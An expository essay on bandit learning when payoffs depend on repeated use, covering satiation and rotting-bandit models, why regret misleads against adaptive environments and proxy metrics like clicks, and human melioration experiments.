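# Optimising against a proxy that changes with repeated use, and what regret analysis leaves out

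## Repeated choice, regret and proxy objectives

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks from the same set of options and receives a payoff after each choice. A music service faces this problem every time a song ends. Always playing the song the listener has liked best works until the listener gets tired of it. The service might do better by resting the favourite now and then, even though each rest means playing something the listener likes less at that moment. The service also can't observe enjoyment directly. It has a record of clicks, skips and finished songs, and clicks may not be the right thing to maximise.

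William R. Thompson introduced bandit problems in 1933 with medical trials in mind. Doctors could assign more patients to a drug as evidence for it came in, instead of leaving the allocation unchanged until the trial ended. The name dates from the 1950s and refers to the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, who were studying how animals and people learn, had human subjects choose between the two levers of a machine whose payouts they did not know.

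In each round of the game, the learner chooses an action (also called an "arm", after the lever on a slot machine) and receives a numerical payoff. A policy is a rule that picks an action from what has happened so far, such as "always play song A" or "play the song with the best average to date". The learner normally wants the largest total payoff over all the rounds. The greedy policy takes the action with the highest expected payoff (the average over chance) in the current round and gives no weight to later rounds.

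### Two reasons not to be greedy

The usual objection to the greedy policy is that the learner does not know the payoffs and has to estimate them. Suppose a listener would finish song C 60% of the time and song D 70% of the time, and the service knows neither figure. It tries D twice and the listener skips it both times, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. D's average is now zero, and if the listener has finished C even once, C's average will stay above zero. A service that always plays the song with the higher average will then never play D again, so it never collects the data that would correct the mistake.

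The solution is exploration, which means deliberately playing songs that look worse to find out whether they are. Much of bandit research is about exploring while losing as little reward as possible. But exploration is needed only because the learner doesn't know how good each action is, and the need shrinks as it learns. In the standard version of the problem, each action has its own fixed distribution of rewards, and today's choice doesn't affect the rewards available tomorrow. A learner that knew those distributions would not need to plan, because the greedy policy of taking the best action every time would be optimal.

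A greedy policy, which always picks the action with the highest immediate payoff, can do poorly when payoffs are use-dependent, meaning that an action's payoff depends on how often or how recently the learner has chosen it. Suppose the service knows exactly how much a listener enjoys each song, on a scale from 0 to 10. Song A gives 10 unless it was also the previous song, in which case it gives 6. Song B always gives 5. The greedy policy plays A first and collects 10. It then plays A in every later round, because a repeat of A is worth 6 and B is worth only 5. Alternating between A and B gives an average of 7.5. Over 100 songs, the greedy policy collects 604 and alternation collects 750.

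The service already had all the information, so more would not have helped. Playing B scores one point less in the current round (5 instead of 6) but four points more in the next (10 instead of 6). A rule based only on the current round's score leaves out that gain.

*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2021) uses the repeated song as one of its motivating cases. It bases a bandit problem on psychological and marketing research into satiation, the decline in enjoyment that comes with repeated exposure. In the model, an action's expected payoff falls with each consecutive use, by smaller and smaller amounts, and recovers towards its original level while the learner leaves the action alone. These smooth changes are a modelling assumption, and real listeners may well tire in less regular ways. Within the model, the greedy policy is not optimal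 in general, even if the learner knows every parameter and nothing is random.

Liu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy is optimal when all the songs are equally good and the listener tires of them and recovers from them at the same rates. The song that gives the highest immediate reward is then the one that has rested longest, so the greedy policy rotates through the songs without being designed to. It can be suboptimal when the songs differ, as with A and B, where the favourite stays slightly ahead of the other song even when the listener is tired of it.

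Planning is difficult even with full knowledge. Two songs and thirty rounds allow 2³⁰ sequences, a little over a billion. In Liu and colleagues' model, the number of states a planner must consider grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

### What regret measures

A total payoff is hard to judge by itself. Suppose a listener finishes 560 of the 1,000 songs a service plays. The service has done well if the listener would have finished even the best song only 57% of the time, but badly if there was a song the listener would have finished 90% of the time.

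Regret is the total reward that the best policy in a chosen set would have earned, minus the learner's own total over the same number of rounds. Where chance is involved, both are expected totals. In the simplest case, each policy in the set repeats a single action throughout. For example, if a listener has a 60% chance of finishing the best song each time it plays, 1,000 plays of it would give 600 finished songs on average. A music service with an expected total of 560 over the same number of plays has a regret of 40.

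Researchers mostly care about how regret grows. A service that settles on a 50% song while a 60% song is available loses a tenth of a finished song per round, so its regret is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 1,000 after 10,000. This is called linear regret, and it occurs when the learner keeps making the same mistake at the same rate. Sublinear regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows like the square root of the number of rounds, it might be 10 after 100 rounds, 100 after 10,000 and 1,000 after a million. The average loss per round then falls from 0.1 to 0.01 to 0.001.

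Sublinear regret counts as success because, in the long run, the learner does as well per round as if it had known the best action from the start. Total regret still rises because a learner that starts out ignorant has to spend some rounds on worse actions to discover that they are worse. In the simple case where each action succeeds with a fixed probability, some policies keep regret within a constant multiple of the square root of the number of rounds whatever the probabilities are, and no policy can guarantee slower growth across all of them.

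The reasoning is sound as long as payoffs don't depend on the learner's past actions. If the listener's chance of finishing a song is 60% regardless of what came before, then the service really could have had the 600 finished songs in the comparison. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) state this condition in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, using losses instead of payoffs. They call an environment "oblivious" if the loss in each round depends on that round's action and on no earlier one. Against such an environment, regret is the difference between what the learner lost and what it would have lost under the best alternative.

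An oblivious environment can still change over time. If a listener prefers slow songs at night, comparing the service with the best single song is still valid, because the service did not cause that preference. The best single song becomes a weaker standard, though, since a service could beat it by playing fast songs by day and slow ones at night. Researchers often accept it anyway, because finding the best sequence may be infeasible when payoffs can change arbitrarily.

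A listener who tires of songs is not oblivious. Song A does not pay 10 a round to a service that plays it every round, and repeating the best single song is not the best the service can do. Arora and colleagues argue that the standard notion of regret loses much of its meaning once the environment adapts to the learner. (There are several ways to redefine it, which differ in what they treat as the alternative.)

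### Goal and proxy

The goal is the quantity one actually wants to increase, which for a well-meaning music service would be something like the listener's enjoyment. A proxy is the measured quantity that one optimises in place of the goal, such as the number of songs finished. A listener may "finish" a song because they have left the room, so enjoyment and finished songs are different quantities, though they are easy to confuse. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the basic reason for using a proxy, which is that decision makers have incomplete knowledge, so they cannot act on the goal itself and must act on something they can measure.

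Recommendation systems are a clear case. Their designers seldom observe preferences directly, as Liu and colleagues point out, and typically train the systems to predict recorded behaviour such as purchases, ratings and clicks. These records are flawed from the outset because they partly reflect what the existing system showed people, and because users with strong opinions are more likely to write reviews.

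An imperfect proxy can still be useful if it tends to rise and fall with the goal. Goodhart's law is the warning that using the proxy may break this connection. The economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it, was a monetary adviser at the Bank of England. Goodhart (2014) recalls in *Competition and Credit Control* that in 1971 the Bank set out to replace direct controls on bank lending with market mechanisms, notably changes in interest rates. The case for the change rested partly on a statistical relationship between money, incomes and interest rates that had looked stable in past data but broke down within a few years. Similar relationships failed in most developed countries around that time, usually worst for the measure of money the central bank had chosen as its guide.

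Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of the 1975 paper on these events, describes running the new system as troublesome. Goodhart's law also dates from 1975. In the wording that Manheim and Garrabrant give as the original, an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". Goodhart later described the line as jocular. It was based on a few years of monetary data, without a worked-out theory.

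The best-known version of Goodhart's law is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the growing scrutiny of teaching and research in British universities. According to *Goodhart’s Law*, FORRT's glossary entry for researchers, Strathern was writing about examination performance. As an upper second-class degree becomes the expected result, it distinguishes less well between students.

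Goodhart's wording is about a relationship between quantities and is hedged with "tend to", whereas Strathern's is about the quality of a single measure and allows no exceptions. Strathern's is probably too strong, because exam marks still carry some information about pupils whose teachers teach to the exam. Manheim and Garrabrant stay closer to Goodhart. They define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between goal and proxy to collapse, and they distinguish several mechanisms that can cause this. They expect the effect to matter more as optimisation gets stronger, and they single out artificial intelligence for that reason.

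A listener tiring of a song and a proxy failing are separate problems, though the same service can have both. If the service could measure enjoyment directly, the drop in song A from 10 to 6 would be a real drop in the goal, and better scheduling would be the whole remedy. But suppose the listener keeps clicking on the familiar song out of habit after it has stopped giving much pleasure. The clicks hold steady while the enjoyment behind each click falls, and a service that maximises clicks gets no sign of the fall. Clicks are then a responding proxy, which is a proxy whose reading, or whose relation to the goal, changes because someone is optimising it.

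So a service can have low regret, correctly calculated, and still serve its listeners badly. How informative the figure is depends on whether the comparison behind it accounts for the environment's response, includes schedules, and uses the units of the goal. To work out what it would have gained by playing song A every time, the service has to use the enjoyment of a listener who has heard A every time, which is 6 a round after the first, not the 10 that A gives after a rest. Among policies that repeat a single song, always playing A is the best, so a service that does this has zero regret until the comparison includes alternation, which gives 7.5 a round. If regret is calculated from clicks, even the best schedule is only the best for getting clicks, and regret can fall to zero while the listener enjoys the music less every week.

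## When the action that pays most now is the wrong choice

An invented example with two actions, simpler than songs A and B, shows when greedy play goes wrong. Action F (favourite) gives a reward of 1 if the learner did not play it in the previous round and 0.5 if the learner did. Action S (steady) always gives 0.4. The learner knows these rewards, and nothing is random.

As with song A, the greedy policy plays F in every round, because repeating F yields 0.5 and S yields only 0.4. Its average payoff approaches 0.5, yet it has zero regret by the standard measure. Alternating between F and S yields 1 and 0.4 in turn, an average of 0.7. Over 100 rounds, the total payoff is 50.5 for the greedy policy and 70 for alternating.

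Playing S after F lowers the payoff in the current round by 0.1 but raises F's payoff in the next by 0.5. This is worthwhile in every round except the last, which has no next round. A learner that ends the 100 rounds with F, F instead of F, S gets a total payoff of 70.1.

For the general rule, let r be F's payoff after a rest, d the drop when the learner repeats it, and c the payoff of S. The greedy policy repeats F as long as r − d is greater than c. Repetition earns r − d per round and alternation earns (r + c)/2, so alternation is better when (r + c)/2 > r − d, which rearranges to c > r − 2d. Greedy repetition is wrong exactly when both inequalities hold:

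r − 2d < c < r − d

With F and S, the greedy policy makes the wrong choice when the reward for S is between 0 and 0.5. Here it is 0.4. If it were 0.55, the greedy policy would choose S after every F, and so would alternate without any planning. If it were -0.1, resting would lose more reward than it restored, and repeating F would be right. Longer runs such as F, F, S can't beat both repetition and alternation, because their average reward always lies between the two (0.63 for F, F, S).

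The greedy policy's loss per round is half the distance between c and the lower limit, which is 0.2 here. So the loss grows as S improves and is largest just before S becomes good enough for the greedy policy to pick it.

### Fatigue that builds up

F's payoff depends only on the previous round. A listener who has heard a song five times in a row is probably more tired of it than one who has heard it twice, and the rebounding bandits of Liu and colleagues allow for this. Every action has a satiation level s, which rises with use and fades with rest. Without random noise, the level and the payoff in round t are

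sₜ = γ(sₜ₋₁ + uₜ₋₁)  and  payoff = b − λsₜ

Here u is 1 in a round when the learner plays the action and 0 otherwise. The share of satiation that carries over to the next round is γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), the action's payoff when fresh is b, and λ sets how much satiation lowers that payoff. With γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, one play lowers the next payoff by 0.5, two plays in a row lower it by 0.75 and three by 0.875, approaching 1 as the plays continue. Each round of rest halves the reduction.

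Liu and colleagues give an example in which the order of plays changes the total. Four rounds are enough to show this if action 1 has a fresh payoff of 1 and action 2 a fresh payoff of 1.875. The greedy policy plays action 2 three times and collects 1.875, 1.375 and 1.125. By the fourth round the payoff of action 2 has fallen to 1, the same as action 1, so either choice brings the total to 5.375. Suppose the policy picks action 1. Playing it one round earlier, in the order 2, 2, 1, 2, would pay 1.875, 1.375, 1 and 1.5, for a total of 5.75. That is 0.375 more from the same four plays, and none of the 16 possible sequences pays more.

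The gain comes from spacing out plays of the same action. In this model, each pair of plays k rounds apart reduces the learner's total reward by λγᵏ. Playing action 2 in rounds 1, 2 and 3 makes two pairs one round apart and one pair two rounds apart, which reduces the reward by 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.25. Playing it in rounds 1, 2 and 4 reduces the reward by 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875.

The same losses explain why greedy rotation is optimal when all the actions are identical, because it keeps repeats as far apart as possible. The learner doesn't need to know γ or λ to follow it.

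A greedy policy can also go wrong without getting stuck on one action. In *Fighting Boredom in Recommender Systems with Linear Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Warlop, Lazaric and Mary simulated a user who tires quickly of a favourite but hardly tires of a weaker alternative. The greedy policy alternated between the two, but it returned to the favourite as soon as that offered a slightly higher immediate reward, and so played it in 66% of rounds. The best schedule gave the favourite longer to recover and played it in 57%.

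### Falling payoffs that do no harm

A reward that falls with use does not by itself make the greedy policy wrong. Suppose F yields 1 on its first play and 0.5 on every later one, however long the learner rests it. After that first play, S yields 0.1 less than F and does nothing to restore F's reward, so the greedy choice of repeating F is correct.

Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016), in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, prove this for any number of actions. Their example is workers who transcribe number plates and get bored, so each job goes a little worse than the last. Researchers now call such problems rotting bandits. An action's payoff falls or stays level each time the learner plays it, and resting it has no effect. The total payoff therefore depends only on how many times the learner plays each action, not on the order.

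The proof works by induction on the number of rounds, but the order of the payoffs explains the result more directly. If action X pays 10, 7, 4 and 1 on successive uses, and action Y pays 6, 5 and 3, a greedy learner with four rounds collects 10, 7, 6 and 5, a total of 28. These are the four largest payoffs available, so no policy can do better. The greedy policy can always take the largest remaining payoff because each action's payoffs come in descending order.

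This argument fails when there is recovery, because the cards no longer keep their values. F's top card is worth 0.5 just after the learner plays F, but it returns to 1 if the learner then skips F for a round.

When payoffs don't recover, choosing the action with the highest current payoff works well even for a learner that doesn't know the payoffs in advance. Heidari and colleagues study a rule that tries every action once and then always picks the one that gave the highest payoff on its latest play. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this rule's total payoff falls short of the best policy's by at most one unit for each available action, however many rounds there are. Noise makes the task harder because a single payoff then predicts the next one poorly. In *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones*, Seznec, Locatelli and colleagues (2019) deal with noise by averaging each action's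 recent payoffs over windows of different lengths. Their method's regret grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds, as it does for good methods when payoffs are fixed.

### Side effects on other actions

The sorting argument also assumes that taking a card from one stack doesn't change the others. Without this assumption, the greedy policy can fail even if rewards never recover. Suppose a rock song gives a listener a reward of 6 the first time and 3 the second, and a pop song gives 5. Hearing the rock song lowers the pop song's reward to 2, but hearing the pop song doesn't change the rock song's reward. With two songs to play, the greedy policy plays rock twice for 6 + 3 = 9, while pop followed by rock gives 5 + 6 = 11.

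Side effects of this kind are likely when actions resemble each other. *Linear Bandits with Memory* (Clerici, Laforgue and Cesa-Bianchi, 2023) describes each song by numbers for its features, such as how much rock and pop it contains. Playing a song lowers the later payoff of every song that shares its features, in proportion to the overlap. If a listener likes only rock and their fatigue lasts one round, then in one version of the model a pure rock song lowers the next rock song's payoff from 1 to 0.5, while a song that is half rock and half pop lowers it only to 0.75.

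Clerici and colleagues prove that the greedy policy can have linear regret in this model even if the listener's tastes are known exactly. They prove the same for a version in which playing a song makes similar songs more enjoyable.

### Alternatives that expire

An action's payoff may also fall with time, whether or not anyone takes the action, as when news goes out of date. If all payoffs change only with time, the greedy policy is optimal because choices don't affect later payoffs. It is also optimal if payoffs fall only with use, as in rotting bandits. But it can fail when some actions' payoffs fall with time and others' fall with use, as Seznec, Menard and colleagues show in *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2020).

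Suppose a service plays one item in each of eight rounds. An album track gives a reward of 1 for each of its first four plays and 0 after that, and waiting does not reduce its value. A news item gives 0.5 each time it is played in the first four rounds and 0 after that. The greedy policy plays the track four times for a total of 4, by which time both items are worthless. Playing the news first gives 2, and the track, which has kept its value, then adds 4, for a total of 6.

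The greedy policy loses 2 over eight rounds. This matches the general result that it can lose at least T/4 (rounded down) over T rounds when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It loses this much even though it always knows the current payoff of both actions.

Knowing that the news will expire does not solve the problem. Suppose the track may either wear out after four plays or keep paying 1 for all eight rounds. The learner cannot tell which from what it sees in the first four rounds. A learner that plays the news n times in those rounds loses n/2 if the track lasts and 2 − n/2 if the track wears out. Whatever n is, one of these losses is at least 1, an eighth of the number of rounds. Seznec, Menard and colleagues prove a lower bound of T/8 (again rounded down) for every learner.

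This is a worst case, and a news editor would usually have some idea of how long an album track stays popular. But that knowledge has to come from outside the problem, because a learner that tries the actions to find out will get the answer too late to use it.

### When staying with one action is right

In some settings, rest makes an action worse. An unpractised skill fades, and so does the goodwill that a company builds up by advertising. Hira, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs*, call such problems "self-degrading". The name is a little misleading, since an action gets worse while the learner neglects it and not while the learner uses it. More exactly, an idle action's condition, as far as the learner can judge it, never improves on average. (Actions that stay frozen while idle also qualify.)

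Hira and colleagues prove that in these problems no policy can beat always playing the best single action by more than a fixed amount, however many rounds are played. Switching between actions can still bring a one-off gain, such as the first few high payoffs from an action whose payoff then declines, but it can't raise the long-run average.

One example concerns communication channels that open and close at random. The sender can't see a channel's state and may switch only after a message has got through. A channel that has just carried a message must have been open a moment ago, and channels tend to stay in the same state, so it will probably carry the next message too. That evidence weakens the longer the sender uses other channels.

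But staying with one action differs from being greedy, because the greedy policy may stay with the wrong one. Heidari and colleagues compare an action that always gives a reward of 0.1 with one that improves with practice, giving 0.01 on its first play, 0.02 on its second and so on up to 1 on its hundredth. Over 100 rounds, the greedy policy never tries the improving action and gets a total reward of 10, while playing that action every round gets 50.5.

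So a payoff that depends on use is not in itself a reason to alternate. Alternating between F and S makes sense because F recovers quickly and little payoff is lost while it rests.

### The cost of planning

To plan for F and S, a learner has to remember only whether it has just played F. In most models it has to remember much more. Warlop and colleagues let an action's payoff depend on the last w choices, which gives Kʷ possible histories for K actions. With ten film genres and a memory of five films, there are 100,000 histories. A learner that treated each history separately would need at least a million rounds to see each one ten times, far more than a film service could get from one user.

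Full planning is also impractical over many rounds in rebounding bandits, so Liu and colleagues study a shortcut called w-step lookahead. The learner plans the best sequence of actions for the next w rounds, plays all of them, and then plans again. When w = 1, this is the greedy policy. They tested the method on five actions over 30 rounds, with known payoffs. Planning all 30 rounds together took 1,610 seconds, whereas plans of up to 15 rounds took no more than two seconds and earned a similar total.

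They also prove a limit on how much the shortcut can lose. Over T rounds, the total loss compared with the best schedule is at most

λγ(1 − γᵀ⁻ʷ)/(1 − γ)² × T/w

with T/w rounded up, and with γ and λ taken as the largest values among the actions. For λ = 1, γ = 0.5 and 100 rounds, planning ten rounds at a time loses at most about 20, or 0.2 per round. The bound is much weaker when satiation lasts. At γ = 0.9 it comes to about 9 per round, which is also the most that satiation can ever take off a payoff, so the guarantee is empty.

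Planning further ahead is not always better. With two-round plans, the best continuation for a learner that has just played F is S, F, which is worth 1.4, and repeating it gives an average of 0.7 per round. With three-round plans, the best continuations are S, F, F and F, S, F, worth 1.9 each, and the average falls to 0.63. Each plan leaves out whatever comes after its last round, so the learner ends every three-round plan on F and plays F twice in a row once every three rounds. Liu and colleagues mention an alternative in which the learner makes a new plan every round and follows only its first step, but they leave it for later work.

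Another way to simplify the problem is to keep less of the history. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) makes payoffs depend on a count of recent plays, and several other models use only the time since the last play. *A Last Switch Dependent Analysis of Satiation and Seasonality in Bandits* (Laforgue, Clerici and colleagues, 2022) reviews some of these. In blocking bandits, an action becomes unavailable for a while after each play. In recharging bandits, an action's payoff grows with the time since its last play, in steps that never get larger. The greedy policy then always earns at least half of the best possible total. F fits this description because its payoff rises from 0.5 to 1 after one round of rest and then stays there. Greedy play earns about 71% of what alternation earns.

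The guarantee no longer holds if the steps can get larger. Laforgue and colleagues give an example in which the favourite yields a reward of 1 after a rest and almost nothing on a repeat, while the alternative always yields 0. If a repeat yields 0.01, the greedy policy chooses the favourite every time, because 0.01 is more than 0. It earns 1.99 over 100 rounds, while alternating between the two earns 50.

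Models that use only the time since the last play give an action the same payoff after two plays in a row as after ten. Laforgue and colleagues therefore base an action's payoff on the time since the learner last switched to or away from it. The payoff can then keep falling during a run of repeats, and during a rest it can rise and fall in any pattern, as when a listener wants certain music at regular intervals. They prove that finding the best schedule in this model is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the number of actions grows.

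Repeating a fixed cycle comes close, though. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and every repeat of an action has the same payoff, some cycle of d rounds has an average payoff within K/d of the best possible, where K is the number of actions. With five actions and a cycle of 50 rounds, the gap is at most 0.1. (If the payoff keeps falling during a run of repeats, the bound is (K + 2)/d.) Such a cycle can be built by repeating the best stretch of d rounds from the optimal schedule. Each action's first play in the stretch may have a lower payoff than it originally did, because the learner arrives with a different history, but its later plays have the same payoffs as before. This lowers the total payoff by at most 1 per action in every d rounds. Finding the best cycle is NP-hard too, so in practice a learner would have to settle for a good one.

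All of this assumes that the rates at which users tire and recover are known. If they aren't, the learner has to estimate them, which can mean deliberately boring users. Liu and colleagues' method begins by playing each action many times in a row, because evenly spaced plays make fatigue easier to estimate.

### Evidence from recommendation systems

Warlop and colleagues looked for boredom in MovieLens-100k, a public collection of film ratings. They ordered each user's ratings by time and gave every genre a recency score based on the user's last ten films. A genre got 1 point if the latest film belonged to it, 1/2 for the film before that, 1/3 for the next, and so on. For comedy, action and thrillers, the average rating fell steadily as the score rose. Drama ratings rose at first and fell only when users had recently seen a lot of drama.

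These patterns fit a model in which enjoyment depends on recent use, but they are weak evidence that repetition caused the lower ratings. MovieLens records when a user submits a rating, which may be long after they saw the film. Users also chose the films themselves, and someone working through many comedies may have started with the ones they liked most.

Even if the boredom is real, planning around it may not gain much. Warlop and colleagues used the ratings to simulate a user with ten genres to choose from, adjusting some of the numbers to make the user's tastes more complex. At the end of the experiment, a greedy policy that knew this user's preferences exactly got an average rating of 3.536, and the best schedule got 3.555, about half a percent higher.

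The difference was much larger in a simulation based on advertising. The company Criteo had shown users two versions of a display, A and B, over 15 days and kept about 350 million records. Warlop and colleagues estimated the chance of a click on each version after every possible sequence of the last ten displays. Always showing B got 46.0% more clicks than always showing A. The greedy policy got 61.3% more than A, and the best schedule got 95.2% more than A, or about a fifth more than the greedy policy. No real user saw that schedule, though, and a planner that picks the schedule with the highest estimate will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high by chance.

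Many systems leave out fatigue. Music services commonly take repeated plays as a sign that a listener likes an artist, and standard methods treat a preference as more certain the more often the user returns. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) objects that this ignores satiation, because users tire of an item as they consume more of it. A system that counts plays this way will treat the preference for a song as most certain when the listener most needs a break from it.

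*Learning to Forget* (2026), a more recent paper, presents a shopping recommender that estimates how long customers take to want a product again. Its developers tested it on 1% of live traffic. The estimates averaged over 300 days for durable goods such as refrigerators and about 15 to 30 days for goods such as tissues. The model inferred these figures from purchase histories, and they reflect need more than boredom, since someone who has just bought a refrigerator doesn't need another. The payoff still behaves much like F's, dropping after use and recovering with time. The range of the estimates suggests that one waiting period for all products would work badly.

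*Learning User Boredom Constraints in Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zvi and Kaminka, 2026) reports a trial of ElliQ, a home robot that suggests games, conversations and health check-ins to older people. The robot's makers had limited how often it could suggest certain activities. For 34 test users, a bandit method chose among the activities those limits allowed. Users accepted 61% of the method's suggestions after two weeks and 68.9% after eight, compared with 64.7% for the robot's usual hand-written rules.

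Zvi and Kaminka take this as a sign that boredom is a key factor. But the trial had no group without the limits, so the improvement may come mostly from the bandit method learning what each person liked. They then designed a method that learns a separate waiting period for each user and activity. It led to longer sessions than standard bandit methods, but only with simulated users programmed to reject anything that came back too soon.

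*Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that each user can take only so much unfamiliar material, beyond which more novelty no longer helps and may drive them away or back to what they already know. If that is right, treating the payoff of S as steady is a simplification too. When a service rests a favourite by playing something new each time, its listeners may tire of new things, and the service would then have to plan for both kinds of fatigue.

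## The point where greedy choice settles, and the best point

When payoffs change gradually, greedy choice can settle into a steady mix of actions, as in the simulation by Warlop and colleagues, and that mix can be bad. *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) illustrates this with a person who lives on caviar and hamburger, both free. Hamburger tastes the same however often the person eats it, but caviar gets less enjoyable the more they have eaten lately.

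Suppose caviar gives a reward of 1 − x, where x is its share of recent meals, and hamburger always gives 0.4. Suppose also that "recent" covers so many meals that one more hardly changes x. A greedy eater chooses caviar whenever 1 − x is above 0.4, which raises x, and hamburger whenever it is below 0.4, which lowers x. The share settles at 0.6, where both foods give 0.4. The average reward is then 0.4, the same as from eating only hamburger.

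The average payoff at a steady share x is x(1 − x) + 0.4(1 − x), or 0.4 + 0.6x − x². It is highest at x = 0.3.

| Caviar's share of meals | Payoff of a caviar meal | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.4675 |
| 0.3 (best) | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.4675 |
| 0.6 (greedy) | 0.40 | 0.40 |

(The comparison is between steady diets. Depending on how the memory of past meals fades, eating caviar in bursts might do better still.)

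At the best share, caviar is worth 0.7 and hamburger 0.4, so the eater gives up 0.3 at every hamburger meal. A greedy eater would abandon this diet at once.

The result holds more generally when one action has a payoff of a − bx, where x is its recent share of choices, and the other has a fixed payoff of c. Greedy choice settles where a − bx = c, which gives x = (a − c)/b. The average payoff is c + (a − c)x − bx², which is highest at x = (a − c)/(2b), where it exceeds c by (a − c)²/(4b). The greedy learner settles at exactly twice this best share, where the average payoff is only c.

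Better caviar doesn't help the greedy eater. If fresh caviar were worth 1.2 instead of 1, the greedy eater would eat it at 80% of meals and still average 0.4, while the best diet's average would rise from 0.49 to 0.56.

These formulas require a − c to lie between 0 and b. If a − c is larger than b, the greedy learner picks the first action every time and keeps some of the gain. If it is larger than 2b, picking that action every time is best.

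### How much weight later payoffs get

Herrnstein and colleagues call greedy choice "melioration". They call the effect of a choice on one's own later payoffs an "internality", after the economist's "externality", a cost or benefit that falls on other people. They describe greedy and optimal choice with a single equation, for a consumer who eats in two periods and whose caviar in period 1 affects enjoyment in period 2:

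(∂U₁/∂C₁ + μ · ∂U₂/∂C₁) / P_C = (∂U₁/∂H₁) / P_H

Here U₁ and U₂ are enjoyment in the two periods, C₁ and H₁ are the amounts of caviar and hamburger in period 1, and P_C and P_H are their prices. The first term is the enjoyment a little more caviar adds now. The second is its effect on later enjoyment, and μ is the weight the consumer gives to that effect. A consumer with μ = 1 counts the later effect in full and maximises total enjoyment, while one with μ = 0 ignores it, which is melioration.

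In the numerical example, the prices drop out because each food takes up one meal. An extra caviar meal yields 1 − x now but makes later caviar slightly worse, and at a steady share those losses add up to x. The equation becomes 1 − x − μx = 0.4, so x = 0.6/(1 + μ), which is 0.6 when μ = 0 and 0.3 when μ = 1.

With a partial weight of μ = 0.5, the share is 0.4 and the average payoff is 0.48, which recovers 0.08 of the 0.09 lost through greedy choice. In general, the eater recovers a fraction 4μ/(1 + μ)² of that loss, so even μ = 0.1 recovers about a third. The average payoff is nearly flat around its peak, so small errors there reduce it only slightly.

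### What people do

Most of the early evidence for melioration came from rats and pigeons. In the typical experiment, one option gave a reward after a certain number of responses on average, and the other had a reward ready after a certain time had passed. The best plan was to work mostly on the first and check the second now and then. The animals roughly followed the greedy rule instead and checked the second far too often, which could lose them between a quarter and a third of the available rewards.

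Herrnstein and colleagues also describe a 1986 experiment in which 17 people had ten minutes to earn money by pressing two keys, at two cents a press. After each press they had to wait before pressing again, always two seconds less for key 1 than for key 2, but both waits grew with the share of key 1 among the last ten presses. Pressing only key 1 therefore earned 67% as much as pressing only key 2. Nobody found the best strategy, and all but one person pressed key 1 more often than key 2. More than 40% of the participants pressed key 1 at least nine times in ten. They had 100 practice presses, but nobody told them what controlled the waits.

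The 1993 experiments replaced the keys with a "money machine", an on-screen picture of two hoppers that dropped coins. Each coin's value, or the time it took to fall, depended on the person's last N choices. People earned about $10 for a session of up to an hour, and in a typical experiment the best strategy paid about 50% more than the greedy one.

In the first of these experiments, 64 people made 400 paid choices. Choosing the left hopper lowered the value of coins from both hoppers, especially the left. Herrnstein and colleagues had in mind a workaholic whose long hours spoil family life as well as work. The greedy point was at about 20% right-hand choices and the best point at about 86%. To compare conditions, they scored each person on a scale from 0 at the greedy point to 1 at the best point. The average was 0.81 when coin values depended on the last 6 choices and 0.67 when they depended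 on the last 20. Most people were thus a good deal closer to the best point than to the greedy one, and they improved during the session.

A second experiment, with 16 people, resembled the caviar problem more closely. On the same scale, people who started with the 20-choice memory scored 0.27, and people who started with the 6-choice memory scored 0.53. After everyone switched to the other condition, both groups scored about 0.5. A longer memory seems to have made the problem harder to work out, but not impossible.

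Distance from the best point is a poor guide to money lost, so a score of 0.5 may be better than it sounds. In the caviar example, someone halfway between the greedy and best points eats caviar at 45% of meals and averages 0.4675, which is three-quarters of the possible gain. The curves in the experiment had a different shape, so that fraction won't carry over exactly.

People did much worse when the payoff was a waiting time. Under a rule like the one in the 1986 study, they went 78% of the way to the greedy extreme when their choices changed how long a coin took to fall, but only 31% of the way when they changed its value. The screen showed values as numbers, whereas people had to judge the waits for themselves.

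Impatience might also explain this, since the greedy choice brought the next coin sooner. In a fourth experiment, the same 64 people earned a cent with each coin in one session and lost a cent with each coin in the other. Impatience should help when people are losing coins, because always picking the faster coin slows the overall rate of coins. People did slightly better when losing coins, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Memory length had a much larger effect. When people were earning coins, they went 85% of the way to the greedy extreme with a ten-choice memory and 46% with a three-choice memory.

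The last experiment tested whether it helps to tell people about the problem. Three groups of 12 played the waiting-time version with different instructions. In the final third of the session, the group with no hint made the greedy choice 86% of the time. The rate was 73% in the group given a vague hint that repeated choices might change the speed of one or both dispensers. The third group was told which dispenser sped up both payoffs when chosen repeatedly and which slowed both down. Its rate was 40%, but only three of the 12 came close to the best strategy and two still chose greedily.

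Some of those who ignored the strong hint said they hadn't fully believed it, or that the results of their choices had made them doubt it. The group with the vague hint chose worse as they gained experience, with greedy choices rising from 58% in the first two-thirds of the session to 73% in the last third.

### Whether a better learner would choose differently

Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) argue in *Melioration as Rational Choice* that greedy choice is to be expected, because the experimenter knows how past choices affect payoffs and the participant doesn't. A participant who wants the largest total, and draws sensible conclusions from what they have seen, may still choose greedily.

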